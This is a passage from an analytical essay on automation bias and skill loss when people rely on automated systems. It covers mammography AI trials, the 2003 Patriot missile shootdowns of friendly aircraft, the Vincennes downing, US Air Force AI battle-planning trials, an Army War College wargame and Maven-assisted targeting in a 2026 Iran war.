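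The two problems could still make each other worse. To reject a wrong suggestion, a radiologist has to read the images well enough to form an independent opinion, and that ability comes from practice. Dratsch's results fit this idea, since the three groups scored almost the same when the suggestions were right, and experience made a large difference only when they were wrong. If relying on AI gives radiologists less practice reading images themselves, they may become worse at spotting its errors and so rely on it even more.

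This loop is plausible, but none of the three experiments tested it. Experienced radiologists may resist bad advice because they are more confident or more used to disagreeing with colleagues, not because they read images better. Experience also protects only partially, since Taib's readers had many years of it and still missed cancers they had found when reading alone.

Dratsch's table also suggests that a hospital might not notice the problem, because its inexperienced and very experienced radiologists could look equally good as long as the AI was right. A department that only tracked results with the AI on would learn little about which radiologists could catch the AI's mistakes.

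### Training with fewer mammograms

AI could reduce radiologists' practice by leaving them fewer mammograms to read. Most of the MASAI radiologists read more than 5,000 a year. If a clinic kept the same staff and screened the same number of women, a 44% cut would leave a radiologist who now reads 5,000 with about 2,800. But a clinic short of radiologists might screen more women or leave posts unfilled, and then each radiologist could read as many as before.

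AI would also change the mix of examinations radiologists read. In the first MASAI report, two radiologists read the images of each of the 208 women with cancer who had the top score, and one read the images of each of the other 36. That makes about 452 readings of detected cancers, compared with about 406 in the standard group. So the radiologists saw slightly more cancers with AI, in little more than half as many total readings, and mainly lost practice with normal mammograms. That could matter too, because Lång and colleagues cite evidence that less experienced readers raise more false alarms. The radiologists also had less practice at finding cancer without a hint, since nearly every examination came with a score.

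For trainees, the bigger risk is never acquiring the skill at all, known as never-skilling. In the MASAI trial, only radiologists with more than two years' experience could read alone, a rule that affected one of the 16. If hospitals kept that rule, newer radiologists would read only the 7% of examinations that have two readers. About one woman in 14 in that group has cancer, so these radiologists would get little practice at finding the one in 200 who has it in ordinary screening. This is a projection from the trial's rules, and hospitals could avoid the problem by giving trainees extra old mammograms to read without AI.

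The available studies of trainees mostly measure how well they perform while using AI. Oettl, Pruneski and colleagues (2026), in *From de‐skilling to up‐skilling*, argue that AI can improve doctors' skills. They cite a study in which radiology residents (doctors training in the specialty) scored lung disease on chest X-rays. Those using AI made fewer errors and agreed with each other 22% more. Oettl and colleagues call this upskilling, but the result doesn't show how well the residents could do without the AI. In the Norwegian colonoscopy trial, the less experienced doctors did better with AI, but the gain did not last after the AI was removed.

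Trainees may also become more confident without becoming more skilled. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* asked residents reading mammograms why they revised their answers after seeing the AI's output. They sometimes changed a rating because the AI had pointed out something they had missed, and sometimes because they trusted it more than themselves. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was trust in the AI.

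Wrong AI explanations can do more direct damage. Tsim and colleagues cite an experiment in which misleading AI explanations made medical students less accurate than they were with no explanation, and the students' confidence no longer matched whether they were right. Tsim and colleagues call the lasting version of this "mis-skilling", where a trainee learns faulty reasoning and mistakes it for knowledge. The experiment does not show that students go on making the same mistakes later.

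Professional bodies and teachers expect problems, but their warnings are not evidence that these have occurred. In its position statement on heart ultrasound, *Artificial intelligence in echocardiography* (Bennett, Wild and colleagues, 2026), the British Society of Echocardiography warns that AI guidance may let people with little training take usable images without knowing enough to recognise a poor image or an important abnormality.

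Pesapane recommends that residents form their own reading before they open the AI's output, and write a brief note whenever they disagree with it. He offers this as a teacher's judgment rather than a tested method, but it would preserve some of the practice in reading images that residents need to check the AI. MASAI's radiologists already worked partly this way, since they read the images before turning on the AI's marks. To give trainees a fully independent first reading, a hospital would also have to hide the risk score.

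## The Patriot missile system's attacks on friendly aircraft in 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, units operating the US Army's Patriot air defence system shot down two aircraft from their own side, killing three airmen. Unlike a radiologist, who can look at a mammogram again if they doubt an AI system's mark, Patriot operators may have about a minute to decide whether their computer is right.

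### What Patriot automates

A Patriot battery has a radar, missile launchers and a control station for the crew. The radar tracks objects in the sky, and the computer works out what each one is from its speed, flight path and other signs. It also uses "identification friend or foe", or IFF, a radio signal that equipment on a friendly aircraft should answer automatically, so the computer treats no reply as a sign of an enemy.

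The crew chooses how much of the remaining work to hand over. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describe the settings:

| Setting | What the system does | What the crew does |
|---|---|---|
| Manual identification | Tracks the object | Labels it friend, unknown or hostile |
| Automatic identification | Labels the object | Can question the label |
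| Semi-automatic engagement | Picks out and ranks threats | Must approve each launch |
| Automatic engagement | Picks out threats and fires | Can stop the launch |

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, worked on Patriot on and off for more than 35 years. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he explains that engineers adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, in more crowded skies, where objects are easier to confuse. Hawley's early research suggested that the automatic mode was unsuitable against aircraft, and when the Army introduced Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use that mode.

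That changed with the 1991 Gulf War. Crews used the automatic mode against Iraqi Scud missiles, which arrived too fast for people to handle every step. The Army was very pleased with Patriot after the war, and by 2002 its official guidance made automatic engagement the default.

Automation did bring a large benefit in 2003. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, reported that Patriot units fired at all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. They stopped eight and probably the ninth, and none caused damage or deaths.

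### The British Tornado

At 2:48 am local time on 23 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. The pilot had just begun to descend and was at almost 18,000 feet. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry into the Patriot attack that followed.

A Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol on the radar display indicated that an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, was coming straight at them. They sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query and got no reply. The crew launched a missile at the target, which was a friendly Tornado jet, and killed both men aboard instantly.

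The Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a loss of power that did not trigger a cockpit warning. All coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted IFF code, but the battery had not loaded it. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. They had no wider information about which aircraft were nearby.

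The computer misclassified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile because its criteria for identifying one were too broad. Programmers had based the criteria on the many such missiles available worldwide, and the Tornado's descent happened to fit them. According to the inquiry, the criteria should have been based on the threat known to exist in Iraq.

The crew had about a minute to decide. The Army had taught them to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, and their training had not focused on spotting false alarms. The inquiry concluded that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have relabelled the Tornado as its flight path changed. But a real anti-radiation missile could have killed them while they waited. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command found they had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within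 the rules.

Requiring human approval would not necessarily have prevented these attacks. Kahn and colleagues report that in some of the 2003 incidents, Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person approved the attack on a misidentified target. The British account, in which the crew launched the missile, is consistent with this.

### The US Navy F/A-18

Two days later, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, and the pilot responded by firing a missile at the battery. Nobody was hurt, according to *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024), a study of how software contributes to military accidents.

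After the Tornado's loss, commanders apparently wanted another check before any launch. Hawley explains that they left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby. The system could then select a target but not fire until someone returned a launcher to "ready".

On 2 April, radar interference caused Patriot to report a ballistic missile that did not exist. Ding describes how this could happen when several Patriot radars stood close together and tracked the same aircraft. The officer directing the battle from battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He only wanted to prepare them, but in automatic mode the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's seeker searched for the missile and found a Navy F/A-18 instead. The pilot, Nathan White, was killed.

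Ricks (2004) reports in *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* that operators at two batteries and a command centre all mistook the jet for a missile. If neighbouring radars had together created the false track, the two batteries' identifications were not independent, though the agreement may have looked like strong confirmation.

The officer either did not know that his order would start an attack or forgot under pressure. The Asiana captain made a similar mistake when he did not realise that his autothrottle had stopped controlling the aircraft's speed. An Army board wanted to reprimand the officer because it believed he had enough evidence to abort the missile in flight. Hawley thought the board was judging him in hindsight, and that the crews in both shootdowns had done what the Army trained them to do.

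The Air Force, which controlled Patriot's operations, then barred the batteries from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a battery to get permission, so in Hawley's view the order took Patriot out of the war. By luck, Iraq fired no more missiles that Patriot needed to stop.

### Why a rare error mattered so much

Coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights during the 30 days of the war, and Patriot units shot down two of the aircraft, or about one for every 20,000 flights. This rate is rough, because a battery might detect some flights several times and others never. But the Patriot units fired at only 11 targets, so almost one in five was friendly.

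How much a crew should trust an alarm depends on how many real missiles are coming. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles and Patriot had made the same two mistakes, only about one target in 450 would have been friendly, and trusting the computer would have made much more sense. The Defense Science Board concluded that Patriot's largely automatic procedures suited heavy missile attacks but were poorly suited to a war with more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile.

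### Hawley's diagnosis

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, the commander at Fort Bliss, then home to the Army's air defence school, asked how crews could stay alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley led the Army Research Laboratory's investigation into the question.

Hawley concluded that the Army had trained crews to follow procedures but had given them little practice in judging what was in the sky. The Army's own board of inquiry criticised the reliance on "rote drills". Soldiers could complete the drills and join a crew without having worked through many difficult or ambiguous cases. This is closest to never-skilling, because they had not acquired the judgment they needed. Automation was partly responsible, since people often assume that a more automated system needs less expertise from its operators, which Hawley calls a myth.

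The crews also had too little experience. After the 1991 war the Army shortened training, staffed crews with less experienced soldiers, and routinely moved people to other jobs before they became proficient. For the soldiers, this was also never-skilling. The Army as an organisation lost expertise, but that could happen without any individual getting worse at the job.

Hawley's third criticism, that crews trusted Patriot without question, resembles automation bias. The term only loosely fits the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado, because their main evidence, the missing IFF reply, supported the computer. They could have given the missing reply less weight, since the encrypted IFF system had often performed badly in exercises. The term fits the F/A-18 case better, if the Army board was right that the officer had enough evidence to abort.

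Time pressure also contributed to the Tornado's loss, because waiting would probably have corrected the label that identified it as a missile. The deadline came mainly from the speed of the supposed missile. Patriot had not raised the pace of work as some targeting software does. The Army added to the pressure by teaching crews to fire early.

There is little evidence of deskilling. Hawley warns that operators can lose their skills when a machine does most of the work, but his example is airline pilots. He reports no tests of how well Patriot crews identified aircraft before and after they came to rely on the automatic mode.

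Hawley has a stake in this explanation because he had warned the Army in a 1992 paper that relying on the automatic mode would cause trouble. He recalls an investigator telling him that the paper had "predicted everything". His account relies on long experience and gives no test scores, but the British inquiry and the Defense Science Board supported part of it, finding that the Army had taught crews to trust the system.

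### Whether better crews would have held their fire

Ding puts more of the blame on how the Pentagon buys software. The Pentagon sets detailed requirements at the start, contractors build to them, and soldiers try the system only when it is too late to change much. Testers had found that Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but the problem was neither fixed nor covered in operators' training. Ding doubts that more experienced crews would have made the system much safer, because they would still have had very little time and information.

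Hawley makes the same complaint about how the Pentagon develops weapons, so the two disagree mainly about how much expertise could have helped. It might have helped a good deal in the Tornado's case, because a crew who knew that Patriot made this mistake would have had a reason to wait a few more seconds. The inquiry thought that waiting would probably have saved the aircraft. But an expert crew with no IFF reply and no wider picture of the airspace might still have fired.

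A different kind of expertise, knowledge of the machine itself, could have prevented the F/A-18 shootdown. The officer needed to know what "ready" meant in automatic mode. A better design could also have required a separate order to fire.

### What changed afterwards

The Army added more oversight of firing decisions and put incidents like those of 2003 into its training. It also taught crews how to question the computer's labels. Hawley thought the most important change was that the Army now accepted that Patriot could be wrong. Ding reports that the military also upgraded the software and changed the displays.

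The British recommendations dealt mostly with the aircraft. They included checking every aircraft's IFF after take-off and modifying the Tornado so that any IFF failure would set off a cockpit warning. The Defense Science Board wanted fixes to the encrypted IFF, safe corridors for returning aircraft, and more human control over Patriot's main actions.

In 2017, Hawley wrote that the Army had not done enough. It had mostly added new material to old courses without making them much longer, and soldiers still moved on before they became experts. During tests of new Patriot software, incidents like those of 2003 still occurred, especially when events departed from the script. He did not say how often, so readers cannot tell whether crews had improved.

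Hawley also doubted that training alone could solve the problem. Like Bainbridge, he thought people were bad at watching a machine for long periods and then stepping in at short notice. Simulators are of limited help, because the extreme situations that most need human judgment are the hardest to rehearse. He still supported a high level of automation against large missile attacks, which could overwhelm a crew trying to make every decision itself.

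### The Navy's approach with Aegis

The US Navy's Aegis system, which protects warships from aircraft and missiles, can do the same tasks as Patriot, including firing automatically. Kahn and colleagues argue that the Army's rules and training favoured decisions made by the machine, while the Navy's favoured decisions made by people.

On an Aegis ship, several qualified sailors help identify a radar track, and they can identify it manually even when the system is in an automatic mode. A 1991 Navy training manual warns that the IFF equipment may not be working properly, and tells sailors to send aircraft to a contact that does not reply. The manual describes their training as "a never-ending process".

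But sailors who follow the manual also assume an aircraft is an enemy if time is short and they cannot get the correct IFF reply. A Navy crew facing the silent Tornado would therefore have had much the same reason to fire. Kahn and colleagues compare what the two services taught, not how often their crews made mistakes. The manual also dates from three years after the worst Aegis accident, so it is not evidence of what that crew had learned.

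### USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes, one of the first ships with the Aegis combat system, was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz. Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airfield used by civilian and military aircraft. The Vincennes shot it down with two missiles, killing all 290 people on board.

The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) found that Aegis had collected accurate data. The airliner was climbing, but a sailor reported that it was descending, and three others agreed with him, though perhaps not independently. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew* reported that the crew also thought the plane was flying as fast as a fighter.

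They had already labelled the airliner an F-14 fighter. An operator had picked up an IFF code that Iranian F-14s used, although the airliner was not sending it. The code may have come from another aircraft, because the operator had to move the area he was querying by hand to follow the airliner and may have left it pointed at the airfield.

The captain, Will Rogers, had less than five minutes to decide. The aircraft was flying towards his ship and did not answer repeated radio warnings. Intelligence reports had warned of a possible attack that weekend. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought the false report that the aircraft was descending was unlikely to have determined Rogers's decision to fire, which came only 20 to 30 seconds later.

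This was the reverse of automation bias, since the crew misread correct information from Aegis. Giving people the final decision did not protect the airliner, but more trust in Aegis might not have protected it either. Kahn and colleagues write that the system identified the aircraft as civilian, whereas Crowe said that Aegis was never meant to identify an aircraft's type and left that to human judgment. The Aegis data showed that the aircraft was climbing, which made an attack less likely but did not rule one out.

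The displays also made the altitude easy to misread. Aegis had no indicator showing whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so operators had to compare readings from different times, in their heads or on paper. Ding reports that Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the company that built the system, had argued for such an indicator in the 1970s.

Aegis may have caused a second problem by giving the airliner a new track number and reassigning its old one to a US Navy aircraft that was landing on a carrier. Anyone who then looked up the old number would have seen an aircraft descending. If that happened, the crew correctly read the altitude of the wrong aircraft. This is a later reconstruction, and the official investigators could not explain the error.

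Crowe recommended looking at ways to show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, and making the most important information easier to pick out. The Pentagon also planned psychological tests to check that Aegis operators were ready for combat, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*.

Accidental shootdowns continue. Toropin's *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* (2026) reports that Kuwaiti air defences shot down three American F-15E fighters in March 2026. More is known about an incident in December 2024, when USS Gettysburg, another Aegis cruiser, shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that a data link called Link 16 had been down for about three hours that evening.

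The Navy attributed the Gettysburg shootdown partly to poor teamwork and a lack of joint training. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* reports that the cruiser had operated with its carrier group on only seven of the previous 45 days. Investigators also found too little "forceful backup", the Navy's term for crew members speaking up when they think a colleague is making a mistake.

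## Battle plans written by AI: US Air Force trials and an Army wargame

Patriot and Aegis crews had only minutes to decide whether to fire at an aircraft. Many other military decisions take longer, because staff officers draft plans and a commander chooses among them. The US Air Force has been testing AI tools that write such plans in seconds. Some military scholars object that officers learn to command partly by planning, so handing that work to a machine could weaken their judgment.

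### How a staff makes a plan

Military planners call a proposed plan a "course of action". It sets out who will do what, in what order and with what support, to achieve the commander's goal. For an air strike, it might give the bomber's route and the refuelling, reconnaissance and jamming it will need.

*Human-Machine Planning* (Chapa and Cantu, 2025) describes how a military staff normally writes a battle plan. The staff forms a temporary team of specialists in operations, intelligence, logistics, communications and other fields. The team analyses the mission, develops several courses of action, compares them and recommends one to the commander. The US Army's version has seven steps, including one in which the staff plays out each course of action as a wargame before the comparison.

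The Marine Corps Association's *Marine Corps Planning Web* lists five tests for a course of action. The course of action must be possible with the time, space and resources available, be worth the sacrifices it requires, accomplish the mission, cover every task, and differ from the other options. To apply these tests, planners need to know a good deal about their own forces and the enemy's.

### The Air Force's trials in 2025

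The Air Force calls its trials DASH, short for Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming. In each two-week trial, several companies and a military team write software for part of the planning process, and military personnel try it on simulated battles in Las Vegas. The Air Force ran these trials, evaluated the plans and announced the results.

In the first trial, in spring 2025, American and Canadian staff worked through one scenario without AI and then a similar one with it. According to Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making 'seven-fold' in Air Force experiment*, the Air Force said that AI made decision-making seven times as fast and made about as many errors as people did. Everyone used AI in the second scenario, so some of the improvement may have come from practice.

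DASH-2, in July, dealt with choosing the best weapon for each target. Major General Robert Claude, who was on the team behind the trials, said that staff wrote three courses of action in about 16 minutes, while AI tools wrote ten in about eight seconds. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calculated that the AI was about 400 times faster per plan.

Some of the AI's plans would not have worked. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, Claude gave the example of a plan that assigned a weapon with an infrared sensor without allowing for cloud. A planner could easily miss this mistake, because the plan looks sensible to anyone who doesn't know the weapon or hasn't checked the forecast.

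The official account was more positive. The U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) described the software's accuracy as "on par with human performance". It also reported that a tool's recommendations were valid 70% of the time, and that one adjustment would have raised this above 90%. The two accounts don't necessarily conflict, since the human plans presumably contained errors too.

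The volume of plans makes the AI's errors harder to catch. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. One person checking a single tool's solutions as they arrived would have had less than 0.6 seconds for each.

DASH-3, in September 2025, tested the writing of complete courses of action. Henley's Air Force press release, *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, reports that 97% of the best tool's plans were "viable and tactically valid". AI produced plans up to 90% faster than traditional methods. People typically took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their plans were viable.

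The 97% score applies only to the best tool, and the release gives no figure for the others. The score also covers only the software's own recommendations, so it does not show how good the officers' final plans were when they used the software. One participant, Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, described some of the AI's output as "about 80% solutions" that gave her team something to build on.

Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team running the trials, gave several reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*. The organisers deliberately put the participants under stress and gave them an hour to solve problems outside their normal training, some involving ships or electronic warfare. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. People and machines received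 the same briefing of about 20 pages, but people often forgot parts of it. The company with the best tool had reworked all the data beforehand so its software could read it.

The 48% is therefore a poor measure of how well an experienced staff plans an ordinary air strike. It also isn't evidence of deskilling, because many of these people had never learned to solve such problems.

The 97% result may not hold in real operations. The simulation could not fully model weather, so organisers introduced its effects by hand, for example by announcing that an airfield had closed. The trial therefore did not show that developers had fixed the kind of error Claude described in DASH-2. Ohlund also said that none of the tools was ready for operational use, and that writing courses of action was only one of 13 steps towards a plan that forces could carry out.

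### The trials in 2026

In May 2026 the Air Force tested tools for three planning tasks together, in a larger trial called MASH. In Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, Captain Adam Sochia said that his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one assignment a week earlier, but could finish five or six in that time with the tool. This is one participant's estimate, and the team had also had a week's practice. Ohlund told DefenseScoop that early results showed a significant increase in speed, but that analysts were still working on the data (*Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, 2026).

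The Air Force held another DASH trial in July 2026 and reported the results on 8 September. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* is less detailed than the 2025 announcements and gives no figures for speed or for the share of plans that would have worked. Researchers compared runs with and without the companies' tools. Elizabeth Frost, who led the trial for the Air Force Research Laboratory, said it had shown that a well-designed system can "free up an operator's cognitive resources". That would support the case for AI planning, but the release does not explain how the researchers measured this effect or what people did with the mental effort they saved.

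Ohlund said future trials would present ambiguous problems with no perfect answer, where people must weigh one risk against another. These would test judgment better than matching weapons to targets does.

None of the published accounts describes a test of the officers without the tools after they had used them. The trials therefore provide a baseline for unaided planning and some evidence about speed with AI, but no evidence on whether using AI changes what officers can do alone. Adding a final run without AI would take little extra work. Two weeks is probably too short for much deskilling, but the run would give researchers a starting point for following the same people over a longer period.

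### "The machine said it was okay"

*AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes a wargame at the US Army War College on 18 July 2025 in which a team became attached to a machine's plan. The players were taking a course for staff officers who work at Army headquarters overseeing a whole region, and the game concerned the Pacific. One team had Donovan, Scale AI's system, which ran OpenAI's GPT-4o language model on a classified network.

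Organisers had at first discouraged the team from using AI because of problems in an earlier game. Once the organisers allowed it, the players immediately asked Donovan for a solution. Its plan looked reasonable, and the players built on it even though it ignored limits on resources and so failed the most basic test of a course of action.

About 30 minutes into the game, they realised that the plan could not work. Even then, one of them defended it by saying, "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf write that relying on the AI discouraged critical thinking, delayed necessary changes and nearly made the team lose the game.

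Wilcox and Metcalf call this evidence "anecdotal and experiential". It comes from one team in one game, and they report no comparison with a team that planned without AI. People also become attached to plans that other people suggest, so a confident colonel with a bad first idea might have caused the same delay.

The incident is an example of automation bias, not deskilling, and the team did find the flaw without outside help.

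*Responsibly Pursuing Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) for the War Fighter* (Wilcox and Pfaff, 2025) reports that in a May 2025 wargame, Donovan guessed at quantities such as travel times instead of calculating them. Better software would make this error less likely. GPT-4o was more than a year old by then, and later models are far more capable. But fewer errors could also make planners more complacent about the errors that remain.

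Wilcox and Metcalf also describe an exercise on 1 July 2025 in which Army strategists drafted a US response to a Chinese cyber-attack. The students never considered Taiwan, and Donovan's output did not mention it. Wilcox and Metcalf take this as a sign that generative AI cannot produce ideas for which it has no precedent, but one exercise with one model is weak evidence for that. The lead instructor said that students had been leaving out Taiwan ever since it dropped out of the news, so the omission may have had little to do with AI. The students also settled on a much less aggressive policy than Donovan had first recommended, which suggests that they were not simply following it.

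### The argument that planning forms judgment

Besides the wargame, Wilcox and Metcalf rely on a distinction in Army doctrine between the "science of control", meaning procedures and information systems, and the "art of command", which includes intuition, experience and judgment. They argue that AI can help with the science of control, but that officers develop the art of command over a whole career, and that routinely handing their thinking to machines "risks atrophying" it.

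They also want planners to "own" a plan, meaning that planners treat the problem as theirs and understand it well enough to answer for the result. They advise officers to think about a problem before asking AI about it, and to stop using AI whenever it weakens their grasp of the plan. Wilcox and Pfaff make a similar point by quoting General Dwight Eisenhower's remark that "plans are useless, but planning is indispensable." They argue that if people benefit from the act of planning, taking them out of it will reduce that benefit.

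In *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement* (November 2026), Brittain-Hale and Soldaat put the argument in the terms of Carl von Clausewitz, the nineteenth-century Prussian general and theorist of war. He used the phrase *coup d'œil* for a commander's ability to grasp a confused situation quickly and see what matters. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat argue that officers develop this ability through education, experience and "the repeated practice of independent judgement". An officer who keeps deferring to a machine gets less of that practice. In their view, even a machine that makes better recommendations than people could do this harm, so their objection applies despite high scores like DASH-3's 97%.

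They add that staffs that all use similar AI systems may lose the variety of views that helps people recognise deception or surprise. They want military academies to make officers write down the reasoning behind their decisions, practise challenging recommendations and keep ways of working without AI.

The argument contains two claims. One is that people understand a plan better if they made it themselves, which would matter as soon as the enemy did something unexpected. The other is that years of planning build general judgment. If AI takes over that work, experienced planners could lose the skill, and junior officers might never acquire it. Commanders usually leave the drafting to their staff, so much of this effect might appear only when today's captains become commanders.

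Neither claim has direct evidence from military staffs. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat cite research in which people accepted automated recommendations 60% to 80% of the time even when these were wrong. This is evidence of automation bias, but it doesn't show that people's judgment had weakened. The argument about officers is similar to Bainbridge's about industrial operators, and both depend on the assumption that people get no equivalent practice elsewhere.

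Students may be most inclined to use AI where they have the most to learn. Chapa and Cantu studied planning exercises at the Marine Corps Command and Staff College in which some students could use a language model. The students were more likely to use it outside their own specialties. An artillery officer, for example, was much keener to consult it when the exercise made him a logistics planner. Consulting it is a sensible way to fill a gap in knowledge, but he would also have been less able to notice its mistakes, and he may have learned less logistics than by working the problem out himself.

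### More options and more time to judge

Supporters of AI planning reply that it gives commanders more options and more time to choose. Ohlund wants computers to work through every combination of air, space, cyber and other forces so that staff can give a commander "the highest quality menu of decisions". A staff with only 16 minutes to write three plans may never consider the best one.

The best account of time saved comes from three captains in a brigade of the 101st Airborne Division, writing for West Point's Modern War Institute. During an exercise at Fort Polk, Louisiana, their plans officer talked through a defensive operation at a map for 20 minutes. Software transcribed him, and half an hour later an AI tool had turned his words into a draft order in the Army's format. The brigade produced three complete orders in about 23 hours each, which the captains considered much faster than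 most brigades under such pressure. They said this gave the commander and staff "cognitive time" to understand the problem and decide which risks to take.

The brigade deliberately kept AI out of the work that Wilcox and Metcalf most want to protect. Officers developed the courses of action themselves, using the map, and the AI wrote them up. In DASH-3, by contrast, the AI tools created the courses of action. The brigade's experience is therefore good support for using AI to write up plans, but much weaker support for using it to create them.

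Even when used for clerical work, the AI made dangerous mistakes. It got unit names wrong, invented names for boundaries and other control measures, and gave travel times that were off by 30 to 60 minutes. Section chiefs caught these errors, partly because the brigade had made the plan itself. The captains recommend that staffs also rehearse planning without the tools, because the connection may fail in combat.

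AI-written options can also help people think. In *AI Is Being Misunderstood as a Breakthrough in Planning. It's Not*, Denzel (2026) describes working as a planner at US Forces Japan and using language models, partly through the Maven Smart System, a military data platform. The models quickly produced several tidy descriptions of the headquarters' purpose, each of which failed at a different point. Comparing them showed the planners which choices the commander had to make. But Denzel saw staffs treat a well-organised AI recommendation as a decision, and warned that working faster could leave too little time for judgment.

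Staff may use the time AI saves to do more work rather than to think longer. Sochia's team at MASH used it to complete five or six assignments instead of one, which left about ten minutes for each. In the first DASH trial, staff handled twice as many problems. Wartime commanders may have good reasons to prefer this, since hitting more targets or responding to more threats can save lives on their own side. But an army that uses the saved time to do more cannot also use it for judgment.

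The U.S. Army's *US Army Command and General Staff College leads AI integration* makes a more direct counter-claim, that wargaming with AI gave student officers a deeper understanding of doctrine and drew their attention to weaknesses in their plans. This is plausible, because playing a plan through many times could teach more than doing so once. To confirm it, the college would have to test the students without AI and compare them with others who had practised in the usual way.

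### A trial that would decide between them

Staff colleges would be a good place to run such a trial. They could randomly assign teams of officers to plan in one of three ways for a year:

| Group | Who creates the courses of action | Who writes the orders |
|---|---|---|
| Planning by hand | Officers | Officers |
| AI as clerk | Officers | AI |
| AI as planner | AI, with officers choosing and correcting | AI |

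All the teams would take the same tests before and after the year. In the first, they would solve an unfamiliar planning problem without AI, and experts would score the plans without knowing which group had written each one. In the second, the teams would prepare a plan in their usual way. The examiners would then take away the AI and change the situation, for example by closing a port, to see how well the officers understood the plan they had just approved. In the third, the teams would keep the AI, but the examiners would plant flaws in its advice, such as the resource problem in the War College game. Observers would also record how each team used any time it saved.

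If officers form their judgment by creating plans, the teams with AI as planner should do worse without the AI than the teams that planned by hand. The teams with AI as clerk should do about as well as those that planned by hand, or better if they spent the extra time thinking. If considering many machine-written options teaches judgment as well as creating plans does, the teams with AI as planner should do as well as the others on every test.

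The main difficulty would be finding enough teams. Suppose 48% of the plans written by hand were viable, as in DASH-3. Each group would need to produce about 380 plans for the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 38%. In practice it would need more, because plans from the same team tend to share its strengths and weaknesses. A single college might have to run the trial over several years or join with others.

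The Marine college ran five planning exercises in the 2024–25 academic year and gave a small number of students AI in four of them. It judged the results from surveys and records of how often students used the tool. It could instead assign the tool at random and score every student's work in a final exercise without it, much as laboratory researchers have done with people working on short tasks.

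A year would be long enough to show whether students learn less when AI does the planning, but not what happens to officers who plan with AI from their first staff job until they command a division. To learn that, the Army would have to repeat the unaided test each time the same officers returned to school.

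## AI-supported targeting in the 2026 Iran war

While the Air Force was testing planning tools on simulated battles in its DASH trials, US Central Command (Centcom), which runs American operations in the Middle East, was preparing to use AI to help choose real targets. The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026, and Centcom planned its attacks with software called the Maven Smart System. On the first day, a US strike hit an elementary school in the town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. Some commentators blamed AI for the mistake, while others thought more AI could have prevented it.

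### What Maven does

Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon project that used computer vision, software that recognises objects in images, to search drone footage. Palantir, a data-analysis company, has since developed it into a system for planning attacks. Klare (2026) explains in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that Maven combines radar signals, satellite and drone images, electronic communications and other sources into one picture of the battlefield. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, says commanders used to consult eight or nine separate systems for this.

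The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026) reports that during planning for the war, Maven also suggested targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance. Maven can propose which unit should attack, by what route and with which weapons. After a strike, it helps assess the damage.

Since late 2024 Maven has included Claude, a large language model made by Anthropic. Accounts differ on how much Claude contributes. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, says it scans and summarises documents, and thinks language models are a long way from making targeting decisions. Klare gives it a larger role, writing that commanders can use the combined system to list targets by type (such as radar stations or missile batteries), rank them, and produce a new list within minutes of receiving damage reports. Olson (2026),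 in *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that Centcom used Claude for "intelligence assessments, target identification and simulating battle scenarios".

Even the smaller role of summarizing information could affect decisions, because an officer who reads only a summary cannot see what it left out. The Pentagon is replacing Claude with other companies' models, after Anthropic refused to allow Claude's use in fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance.

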